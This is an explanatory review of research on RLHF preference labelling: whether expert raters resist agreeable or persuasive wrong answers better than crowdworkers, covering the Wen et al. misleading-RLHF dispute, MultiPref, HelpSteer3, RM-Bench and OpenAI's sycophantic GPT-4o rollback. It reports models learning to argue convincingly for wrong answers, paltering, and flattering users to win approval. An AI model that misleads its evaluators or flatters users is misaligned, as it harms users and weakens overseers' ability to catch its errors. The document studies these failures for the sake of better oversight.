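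In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers and programs. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The convincing errors therefore seem to have come from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF pipeline that misled people without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026). They inspected the code and found that the training cut each passage off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. For most questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer.

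The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not check claims or quotations against the text. A model trained with this reward model can do little but guess and then argue well. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the trained model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then ran a corrected version with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original set-up had stayed at about 50%.

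This is good evidence that the missing text caused much of the problem. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning step but cut the passages again, accuracy fell well below 72%, though it no longer declined as the reward rose. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from the other changes.

They also didn't repeat the human study. Their model still answered 28% of questions wrong, and nobody knows whether training had made those answers more convincing. A model can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more persuasive.

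The critique is weaker for the programming experiment. The training cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this and related faults explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun that experiment, or the reading experiment with the task-specific reward.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend both choices. They say popular training software often truncates text, and many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They stand by their claim but accept that people may disagree about where unintended deception begins.

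The second defence is only partly convincing. A hurried person can still look up one quotation, but the paper's reward model couldn't check anything, and the paper doesn't mention that the model lacked the passage. Truncation this severe is also a poor guide to how developers train current models, which can read far longer documents.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can encourage a model to mislead, and other evidence supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to mislead). That experiment measured satisfaction and the style of the answers, not whether skilled people accepted false ones.

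The flaws in the training affect how the wrong outputs arose, but they don't change how the evaluators responded to them. Skilled people with a bonus at stake and a few minutes to decide accepted between 48% and 70% of the later model's wrong outputs. If a model learned to argue this well in some other way, its developer should expect evaluators to accept many of its wrong outputs too. It is much less certain how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

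### Time or expertise?

These results don't show whether specialists resist persuasive answers better than crowdworkers do. Wen and colleagues included no lay group and say they didn't study evaluators of varying ability. Crowdworkers might have accepted 90% of the same wrong answers, or they might have done as well as the teachers and editors, since nobody can read the whole passage in three minutes.

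They also had no group without a time limit. The correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people who worked without a time limit, so the questions are answerable. But because these people's answers defined what was correct, their accuracy can't serve as a comparison. These people also never had to resist a model's argument.

*The PERFORM Study* measured how a time limit affected medical residents in obstetrics and gynaecology. They answered 73.2% of clinical questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. Language models also scored lower on the timed questions (67.5% against 76.9%), so those questions may have been harder. After adjustment for difficulty, the residents' timed score was 56.5%, which reduces the drop from about 24 points to about 17. The residents were answering the questions themselves rather than judging a model's answers. A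 finished answer could help a hurried doctor by suggesting something they had forgotten, or mislead them by making a wrong option seem certain.

Studies that vary only the time experts have to review AI output are hard to find. Some studies have given experts much more time than Wen and colleagues did, and the experts still missed a lot.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, recruited PhD students to check long research reports written by AI systems. The students were domain experts who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area of the report. They had proposed the research questions themselves, and they picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. They had to decide whether the scientific literature supported each claim.

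Some of the claims were hidden tests to which the researchers already knew the answer. The researchers had planted an error in most of these, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

The published counts put the experts' false positive rate, the share of false claims they accepted, between 28% and 47%. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, and the experts misjudged 56 of the 143. The rate is 28% if they wrongly rejected all 23 true claims and accepted 33 false ones, and 47% if all 56 mistakes were false claims they accepted. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, so the low accuracy reflects a willingness to accept plausible statements.

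The whole project took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims. If the effort was spread evenly, the first pass took about 15 minutes per claim, five times as long as Wen and colleagues' readers had for a whole question. That may still have been too little time. Huang and colleagues say that a difficult claim can take hours to check, and in a pilot they noticed that annotators' attention faded over long sessions.

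The pilot also showed how narrow useful expertise can be. A PhD-level annotator who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models was often slower and less accurate on a report about how such models retrieve documents. Senior academics knew the field more broadly than current students but were often worse at noticing fine details. A developer who hires annotators by job title could easily get someone who works in the field but hasn't read the relevant papers.

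McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that contractors whom OpenAI used to train ChatGPT caught substantially fewer bugs in code than language models did. The bugs were subtle ones that other contractors had inserted. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it and look things up.

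McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to three causes, in order of importance: the contractors wrote short reviews with few comments, they lacked some relevant knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and the bugs were difficult. If that ranking is right, looking harder would have helped the contractors more than knowing more. The bugs were unusually hard because the people who inserted them had checked that an AI reviewer sometimes missed them.

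Experts may also spend their time on the wrong checks. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), domain experts carefully compared a system's answers with the relevant papers and scrutinised numbers, tables and mathematics, but overlooked errors in the citations. The researchers suggest that the experts didn't know language models often invent references, and that checking bibliographic details was a burden in a time-limited session. A crowdworker who had seen many invented references might have thought to check them.

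### Accuracy with AI assistance

Huang and colleagues' experts were much more accurate when they had help from an AI agent. After the experts' first pass, the agent searched the literature and gave its own verdict on each claim, with reasons. Where its verdict differed from the expert's, the expert looked again and decided whether to change the label. The researchers repeated this twice with stronger agents. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% in the first round, then to 85.3% and 90.9%. Together, the three rounds removed about three-quarters of the original errors.

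The published percentages for the first of these rounds convert to the following counts:

| Before the second look | Claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert and agent both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts changed their minds 80% of the time when the agent was right and they had been wrong, but only 17% of the time when the agent was wrong and they had been right. They ended up more accurate than the agent alone, which got 73% right. The 17% is 4 claims out of 23, so the true rate could be from about 5% to 39%. Even so, this is one of the few direct measurements of how often experts accept a wrong argument from an AI system in their own field.

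The conditions were favourable, though, because the experts had committed to a verdict before they saw the agent's, and the researchers had warned them that the agent could be wrong. Someone who labels preferences sees the persuasive answer first and has no earlier verdict to defend. The last row also shows a limit of this method. If the expert and the agent make the same mistake, no disagreement prompts the expert to look again.

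We can't tell how much of the recovery came from the AI, because the experts also had more time and saw the same claims repeatedly. The three extra rounds took about half as long as the first pass. Some experts might have found many of their own mistakes in that time without help, but Huang and colleagues had no group that rechecked its answers unaided. They also had no lay group, so people who don't know the field might improve just as much.

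McAleese and colleagues' contractors also did better with help. When contractors started from a list of problems written by CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find errors in code, their reviews covered substantially more of the real problems than those of unassisted contractors. The model alone caught about as many bugs as the assisted contractors but reported more that didn't exist, and the contractors often deleted its comments. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) had earlier found that labellers reported more flaws when a model suggested some, and that most of the extra flaws came from those suggestions.

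This kind of help works because confirming an error is usually easier than finding it. An expert who would need an hour to find a faulty step in a proof may need only a minute to confirm the fault once someone points to it. In the terms of the earlier formula, a good pointer makes a hidden error visible, so the expert can recognize it within the time limit.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them after the checker pointed them out, although the main conclusions still held after revision. These are case reports, so they don't show how many errors the checker missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

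Other AI reviewers may miss the same errors people do. In another case from the same paper, three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with a repaired proof, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. An expert who relied on the first three reviews would have been falsely reassured.

### When the help sways the reviewer

An AI verdict is a confident statement that a rater may accept without checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten kinds of AI help for raters fact-checking answers from Google's Gemini. Raters relied too much on the AI assistant when it showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Showing only search results and relevant quotations helped raters when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

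These raters were crowdworkers, not experts. Once practice had made them more accurate, seeing the evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help reduced it. If experts resemble practised crowdworkers in this respect, showing them an AI's verdict could make their labels worse. But Huang and colleagues' PhD students did benefit from help, perhaps because their claims were much harder to check and they had more to gain from a pointer.

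*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this risk with 12 people who had teaching experience. They scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, first alone and then after seeing an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. Given one altered and one sound score, participants agreed less with the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They were clearly using their own judgement, but they could still be fooled. The researchers kept only errors that anyone could verify from the video, so the test measures participants' care more than their knowledge of the subject.

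Where the researchers hadn't altered the scores, the AI's comments reduced the teachers' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This modest gain probably overstates the benefit in practice, because it leaves out the cases where the researchers made the AI mislead the teachers, and because the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments.

Tools that save time don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking AI agents' work, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster checking is still useful to a developer who pays experts by the hour, but it becomes a problem if reviewers stop checking sooner because they feel more confident.

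The same can happen when people do their own research. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), laypeople read answers from GPT-4 and then looked for evidence online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. When people instead read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model, they were more accurate on questions it had got wrong, though not overall.

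Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Much of the benefit probably came from people who already knew something the model didn't. On factual questions, those who talked to the model longer were less likely to be right. This suggests that subject knowledge can protect a reviewer, but only where it goes beyond what the model knows, and that advantage shrinks as models improve. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which tested whether people and models could spot flawed reasoning, some models already outperformed the human experts, particularly on a set of medical questions.

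## Preference data labelled by specialists and what a reward model learns from it

Most of the experiments so far involved a few dozen raters and a few hundred judgements. Developers train reward models on tens of thousands of preference labels, so large public datasets give a better idea of what specialists contribute in practice. MultiPref, the dataset that Jha analysed, is the most useful here because two experts and two crowdworkers labelled each pair of answers.

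### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which used the dataset to test a way of learning how strong a preference is. The 227 raters included experts with a graduate degree in the subject. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), raters chose an overall winner and also compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The dataset records how strong each preference was and how long the rater took.

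Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that for about 39% of the pairs, raters preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Kappa across all the raters was only 0.268, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Most of this disagreement had little to do with facts. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes in a sample of diverging pairs and found differences in length in 38% of them and errors in only 14%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and specialist training would not help a rater choose between them.

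If the sample is representative, only about 5% of all pairs have both a disagreement among the raters and an error that Zhang and colleagues noticed. They may have missed errors that only a specialist would see. Still, if experts are better than crowdworkers at rejecting wrong answers, that advantage would affect a small part of MultiPref, and an average over the whole dataset could easily hide it.

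### Traits that each group rewards

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups in *Feedback Forensics*. They used a language model to decide which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as verbosity, and then measured how closely the raters' choices followed that trait. Their measure, "strength", is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the answers. A positive strength means that raters tended to choose the answer with more of the trait. Each group has two figures because each pair had two raters of each kind.

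| Trait | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | -0.26, -0.27 | -0.31, -0.32 | -0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

Experts rewarded the same traits as crowdworkers, but a little less strongly. If one answer were clearly longer in every pair, these figures would mean that crowdworkers chose the longer one about 69% of the time and experts about 66%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb.

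But noise could produce the same pattern. If experts disagreed with one another more than crowdworkers do, their choices would follow every trait less closely, including the good ones. Four of the five figures for experts are about 12 to 16% weaker than those for crowdworkers, roughly the even reduction that extra noise would cause. If experts resisted style because they were attending to accuracy, their choices should follow factual correctness more closely than crowdworkers' choices do.

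The published comparison can't settle whether expert annotators resist agreeable and confident answers. Findeis and colleagues tested 40 traits, including factual correctness, agreement with the user and confident statements, but their table covers only the five on which the annotators differed most. The smallest difference in the table is 0.06, so experts and crowdworkers can't have differed by much more than that on any of the other traits.

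However, a rare trait can't have a high strength. Suppose the answers differ in how much they agree with the user in only 10% of pairs. If kappa on those pairs were 0.5 for crowdworkers and 0.1 for experts, a very large difference, the strengths would be 0.05 and 0.01. The gap of 0.04 would be too small to appear in the table.

The language model was also a poor judge of accuracy. On a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with them on which answer was more factually correct only about 64% of the time, compared with 84% on which was more confident. A real difference in how much experts care about accuracy would therefore look smaller than it is.

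### A regression that could separate the groups

MultiPref would allow a much more direct test. For each pair, let T be +1 if answer A is more confident, -1 if B is, and 0 if they are about equal. Let C record in the same way which answer is more accurate, and let E be 1 for an expert and 0 for a crowdworker. A logistic regression would then fit:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \alpha + \delta E + \beta_T T + \beta_C C + \gamma_T (E \times T) + \gamma_C (E \times C)$$

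P(A) is the probability that the rater prefers A. The weight β_T measures the effect of confident wording on crowdworkers' choices, and γ_T measures how much that effect differs for experts. The δ term matters little because it only shows whether experts choose the answer labelled A more often than crowdworkers do. To study agreement bias, researchers would replace T with a variable indicating which answer agrees more with the user and restrict the data to prompts in which the user is wrong.

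Suppose β_T is 0.4 and γ_T is -0.2. Between two equally accurate answers, crowdworkers would choose the more confident one 60% of the time and experts 55%. The experts' lower rate could come from resistance to tone or from noise in their choices, and γ_C helps distinguish the two. If accuracy has a larger effect on experts than on crowdworkers while tone has a smaller one, the experts are probably resisting the tone. If both effects are half as large for experts as for crowdworkers, the experts are probably just less consistent.

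The comparison would hold the answers fixed, which most of the earlier studies couldn't do. But nobody assigned the tone at random, so the confident answer in a pair may be better in ways that C misses, and experts may be the only ones to notice. Someone other than the raters would also have to check which answers are accurate, because using the experts' own truthfulness labels for C would assume that tone hadn't affected them.

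Researchers could use the recorded times to test whether hurried experts lose their advantage. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people differ in their usual speed and that complex text takes longer, so each rater's time is best compared with their own time on similar pairs. A fast choice may also mean that the better answer was obvious, so researchers would need to check whether fast choices depend more on tone than slow ones when the answers are equally hard to judge.

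### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is four times as large, with 40,476 pairs, but different raters labelled different subjects. Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for the 4,918 science and mathematics pairs and experience as a software engineer for the 8,857 coding pairs. Raters of the 8,063 multilingual pairs had to be fluent in the language. The remaining 18,638 general pairs had no subject requirement.

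All the raters could search the web but couldn't use language models, and the guidelines encouraged them to check claims. If a question rested on a false premise, the guidelines generally favoured the answer that addressed it, which is close to an instruction not to reward agreement with a mistaken user. If these raters did choose corrections more often, that instruction might explain it as much as their degrees do.

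The dataset leaves out some of the subjects in which expertise matters most. Raters had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so they would have skipped the question about antibiotics for a cold.

Specialists here also preferred longer answers. The winning answer was on average 10.6% longer than the losing one in science and 19.4% longer in coding, compared with 8.7% among the general raters. The prompts differ, though, and a coding answer may need to be long. The science raters used a word related to correctness in 62% of their explanations for their choices, compared with 49% for the general raters.

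### Style and substance on RM-Bench

Wang and colleagues reported that a reward model trained on part of this dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 12 points above the best published result at the time. We can't tell whether expertise explains the gain without knowing what the benchmark tests.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 prompts on chat, coding, mathematics and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with a factual error, and people checked both. Unit tests and known solutions determined which coding and mathematics answers were right. A reward model passes a comparison if it gives the better answer the higher score.

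In one example, style affected a reward model's score more than correctness did. The model gave 4.48 to a short, correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

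RM-Bench includes each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "Normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the three "Easy" ones, the better answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted, and in the three "Hard" ones, the worse answer is. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on length or formatting will do well on Easy and badly on Hard. One of the leading reward models that Liu and colleagues tested scored 46.6% on Hard, slightly worse than chance.

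Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on different parts of their data:

| Training labels | Requirement for raters | Overall | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| General, science and coding together | Mixed | 79.9% | 92.1% | 71.1% |
| Science | Relevant degree | 78.4% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| General | No subject requirement | 77.1% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
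| Coding | Software engineering work | 73.5% | 94.0% | 52.2% |

NVIDIA's vendor selected the raters behind the record score for fluency in a language. They may have been specialists in translation, but they didn't have to know the subject of the prompt. Their labels also favoured longer answers the least (3.6%), which probably helps explain the high score on Hard.

The comparison between science and general labels is the best evidence in this table that expertise helps. Degree holders' labels produced a slightly better reward model from about a quarter as many pairs. But the 1.3-point difference is small enough to be chance, and the two sets of prompts cover different topics, so the raters' knowledge may not be the cause.

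The engineers' labels gave the worst overall result. Even on RM-Bench's coding questions, the model trained on them scored 65.5%, only slightly above the one trained on general labels (63.1%) and below the one trained on science labels (68.5%). Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to their instructions, which told the engineers to consider comments and coding style, whereas the benchmark rewards only correct code. Even with annotators who can find bugs, a developer's instructions can train a reward model to favour something other than correctness.

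About half of the 12-point gain could have come from the newer starting model and the changed training method rather than from new labels. An earlier NVIDIA reward model trained on HelpSteer2 data scored 70.7%, while the newer language model that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 77.3%.

RM-Bench also provides little evidence about agreement or confidence. Liu and colleagues varied only length and formatting, and didn't compare users who hold a mistaken belief with users who don't, so a reward model could score 100% on the benchmark and still prefer a flattering answer.

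### High agreement after filtering

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, far above the 0.268 in MultiPref. Most of the agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference may come from steps taken after the raters had finished, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that its raters were much more reliable.

Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-point scale. Wang and colleagues then kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped any pair on which even those three were too far apart. If five raters who knew nothing flipped coins to choose between "Response 1 is better" and "Response 2 is better", at least three would always choose the same response, so the three labels kept would agree perfectly.

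An earlier NVIDIA dataset suggests how much filtering labels can raise measured agreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with every label included, while HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.878 after filtering. The first figure comes from separate scores for each answer and the second from direct comparisons, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the general raters (0.896), the scientists (0.894) and the engineers (0.897) had almost identical kappas despite their different qualifications, which may also reflect the filtering.

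Removing annotators who disagree with the majority makes sense if they are careless. But if two out of five chemists notice a subtle error that the other three miss, the filter removes the two who were right.

Even without any filtering, raters can agree because they share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why more labels don't fix this. Independent random errors mostly cancel out, so averaging 100 labels makes the typical error ten times smaller than that of a single label. But if every rater also leans 5 percentage points towards the flattering answer, averaging more labels doesn't reduce that lean.

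This holds even if the raters never influence one another. Correlated errors are an additional problem, because each new rater adds less information. Five raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 provide only about as much information as 2.8 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on stress. They hypothesize that raters who work under strain may come to prefer emotionally validating answers, and that raters who share working conditions may shift in the same direction. They propose a way to test this, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labelling. Their argument about averaging applies to any bias that raters share, so it doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

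Specialists can easily share an error, because they may have learned the same outdated fact or work for a vendor that trains them all in the same way. HelpSteer3-Preference may show such a vendor effect. Scale AI supplied the general, science and coding raters, and all three groups tended to give firm verdicts. Raters from another vendor, Translated, did the multilingual work and more often called an answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues think the vendors may have trained their raters differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality.

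### From raters' choices to reward gaps

Whether a shared lean matters for the assistant depends on how often it changes the raters' choices. The table below uses invented rates. The reward gap comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the last two columns apply the formula from Shapira and colleagues to an assistant that starts equally likely to give a truthful answer or an agreeable wrong one. β is the weight training gives to reward.

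| Raters who choose the agreeable wrong answer | Reward gap in favour of truth | Agreeable answers after training, β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.41 | 40% | 12% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 55% | -0.20 | 55% | 73% |

Suppose the first row describes crowdworkers and the second describes experts on questions they can judge well. The experts' labels more than triple the reward gap. But both groups' labels train the assistant to tell the truth, and with strong training even the crowdworkers' labels remove most of the agreeable answers, so the improvement from 40% to 20% matters less than it might seem.

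Expert accuracy falling below 50% matters far more. In the third row, the prompts are so difficult that most experts choose the agreeable answer. The reward gap is negative, so training favours agreement, and the harder the developer trains, the more often the assistant gives the wrong answer. If experts are right slightly less than half the time on such a prompt, the assistant can get it wrong three times out of four.

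A group's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often the trained assistant will give the agreeable answer. Suppose experts wrongly choose that answer 20% of the time on four-fifths of prompts and 55% of the time on the rest, or 27% of the time overall. At β = 5, the assistant trained on their choices gives the agreeable answer about 15% of the time. If raters made the mistake 40% of the time on every prompt, the assistant would give the agreeable answer only 12% of the time. Real crowdworkers would presumably do worse on the hard prompts too, so this is no reason to prefer them. But it does mean a developer should look for the questions that most of its specialists get wrong.

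Combining labels by majority vote widens the reward gap, whichever answer it favours. If each of five experts has a 55% chance of choosing the agreeable answer, the majority chooses it about 59% of the time. The gap changes from -0.20 to -0.38, and at β = 5 the share of agreeable answers rises from 73% to 87%. Keeping only the three labels that agree most, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, would have a similar effect.

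Majority votes also hide how divided the raters were. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on every individual label. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the model trained on majority labels still gave one answer a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 58% for the other model. Both models treated pairs on which raters disagreed much like pairs on which they agreed. If two experts chose the correction and two crowdworkers chose the agreeable answer, that split would be useful information, but standard reward models seem to lose most of it.

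### Rare persuasive answers

The examples above assume one truthful and one agreeable answer per prompt. A real assistant can word an agreeable answer in many ways, and Shapira and colleagues show that the highest-scoring versions can come to dominate under strong training. In their mathematical counterexample, one kind of answer scores higher on average, but training eventually favours the other kind because a few of its answers have very high rewards.

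This could also happen with specialists. Suppose all truthful answers have a reward of 1 and 99% of agreeable answers have a reward of 0. About 73% of specialists would choose a truthful answer over one of these. The other 1% of agreeable answers are so persuasive that they have a reward of 3, and about 88% of specialists would choose one of them over a truthful answer. If specialists compared a truthful answer with a random agreeable one, they would still pick the truthful answer 72% of the time.

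At β = 1, the trained assistant gives an agreeable answer about 30% of the time. At β = 5, it gives one more than 99% of the time, and nearly all of those answers are persuasive. Specialists who looked quite resistant when they labelled the data would have trained an assistant that deceives most of them. The formula describes the ideal result of training, and a real assistant might never produce the rare answers during training. But the example shows why a low average error rate isn't enough, and it fits with Wen and colleagues' finding that wrong outputs became harder to catch after RLHF.

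According to Shapira and colleagues, training changes little if the assistant is already nearly certain of its answer, whatever the user believes. With the reward gap of -0.20 and β = 5, an assistant that agrees 1% of the time before training agrees 2.7% of the time afterwards, rather than 73%. Biased labels should therefore do the most harm on questions where the assistant is unsure, which may well be the ones specialists also find hard.

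### Length as a real example of amplification

Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much training can magnify a modest preference, in this case for length rather than agreement. In the general, science and coding labels, preferred answers were 9 to 19% longer than rejected ones. When the researchers trained an assistant using a reward model based on these labels, its average answer on one benchmark grew from about 1,830 characters to 6,920. With the multilingual reward model, the average stayed at about 1,830.

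When asked for a folk tune in a simple text notation, the assistant with the longer answers also explained the notation, recommended software and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues think a beginner might appreciate this, and this assistant scored higher than the other on all three of their benchmarks. However, language models graded those benchmarks, and in MultiPref, GPT-4 rewarded verbosity at least as strongly as any group of people did. No rater had asked for answers almost four times as long. Many of the labels came from people with degrees or engineering experience, but their expertise didn't prevent the extra length.

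If a small lean towards agreement behaves in the same way, developers may need to correct the reward as well as the labels. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making an assistant more sycophantic, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a mistaken user. In the example with a gap of -0.20, a penalty of 0.20 makes the two answers' rewards equal. This doesn't make the assistant prefer the truth, and someone or something still has to determine whether the user is mistaken. Specialists might be more useful for determining that than for choosing between finished answers.

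Researchers could use MultiPref to test how expertise affects the reward itself. They could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers', then have both models score the agreeing and correcting answers that Shapira and colleagues used. If the experts' model favoured agreement on clearly fewer prompts, the difference would have to come from the raters, because the training pairs would be the same. Any extra noise in one group's labels would also affect the result, so a null result would be harder to interpret.

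### What developers disclose about their specialists

NVIDIA has disclosed an unusual amount about its preference data. Wang and colleagues name the vendors, describe the entry requirements, list the countries where the raters live, and publish the full guidelines and the dataset. But they don't report how often specialists chose an answer that endorsed a user's mistake, and they didn't have general raters label the science or coding pairs for comparison.

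Much less is public about the specialists who label data for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Wang and colleagues had to cite xAI's job listings and two vendors' websites to show that these companies still hire specialists. These pages don't show what share of a company's preference labels comes from specialists, how long they spend on a pair or whether they judge prompts outside their field.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a similar problem in auditing preference data. Outside researchers can usually see the prompts, answers and choices, and often the time of each label. They can't reliably tell which labels came from the same person, and they rarely know how long an annotator had been working or what they had seen before. Some of the tests Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would need data that only developers hold.

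A developer could fill much of this gap without revealing its whole dataset. It could take a few hundred prompts in which the user is wrong, have crowdworkers and specialists in the relevant field choose between a correction and an agreeable answer, and publish both groups' choices with no outliers removed.

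## Expert testers and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare published account of experts and users disagreeing about an agreeable model. Users liked the update in tests, but some of the company's expert testers felt something was off.

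### Users' approval as a reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

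Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing rewards score a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and that each of two changes shifts this difference by 0.25 towards flattery. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, the formula from Shapira and colleagues with β = 5 predicts flattering answers 12% of the time before the changes, 32% with one change and 62% with both. A developer who tested each change separately would still see mostly candid answers.

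Unlike a preference label, a thumbs-up is a rating of a single answer, with no correction beside it for comparison. It also comes from the user, who has a stake in the prompt that a third-party rater lacks. Someone whose business plan has just been highly praised may sincerely click thumbs-up.

Collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from different users might not help. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that no measured trait, including experience with AI, significantly changed how much sycophancy raised people's approval. Users may also approve of answers that leave them worse off. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites one experiment in which sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair relationships, and another in which it could keep them from correcting technical misconceptions.

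Still, approval is often a useful signal. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Agreement is often deserved too, which is partly why Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that training on preference data doesn't uniformly make models flatter users.

OpenAI doesn't say what the primary reward signal consisted of. If it came largely from hired raters, the case would suggest that their labels discouraged sycophancy better than users' clicks did. But the signal could equally have come from a language model applying written rules.

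### Good numbers and a feeling that something was off

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of test prompts. None of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results suggested that people liked it.

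That test was a weak check on this update because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. If flattery earns thumbs-ups, a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved.

The expert testers worked inside OpenAI and spent a lot of time talking to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who had internalised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, even though OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were, what subjects they knew or how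 many had doubts.

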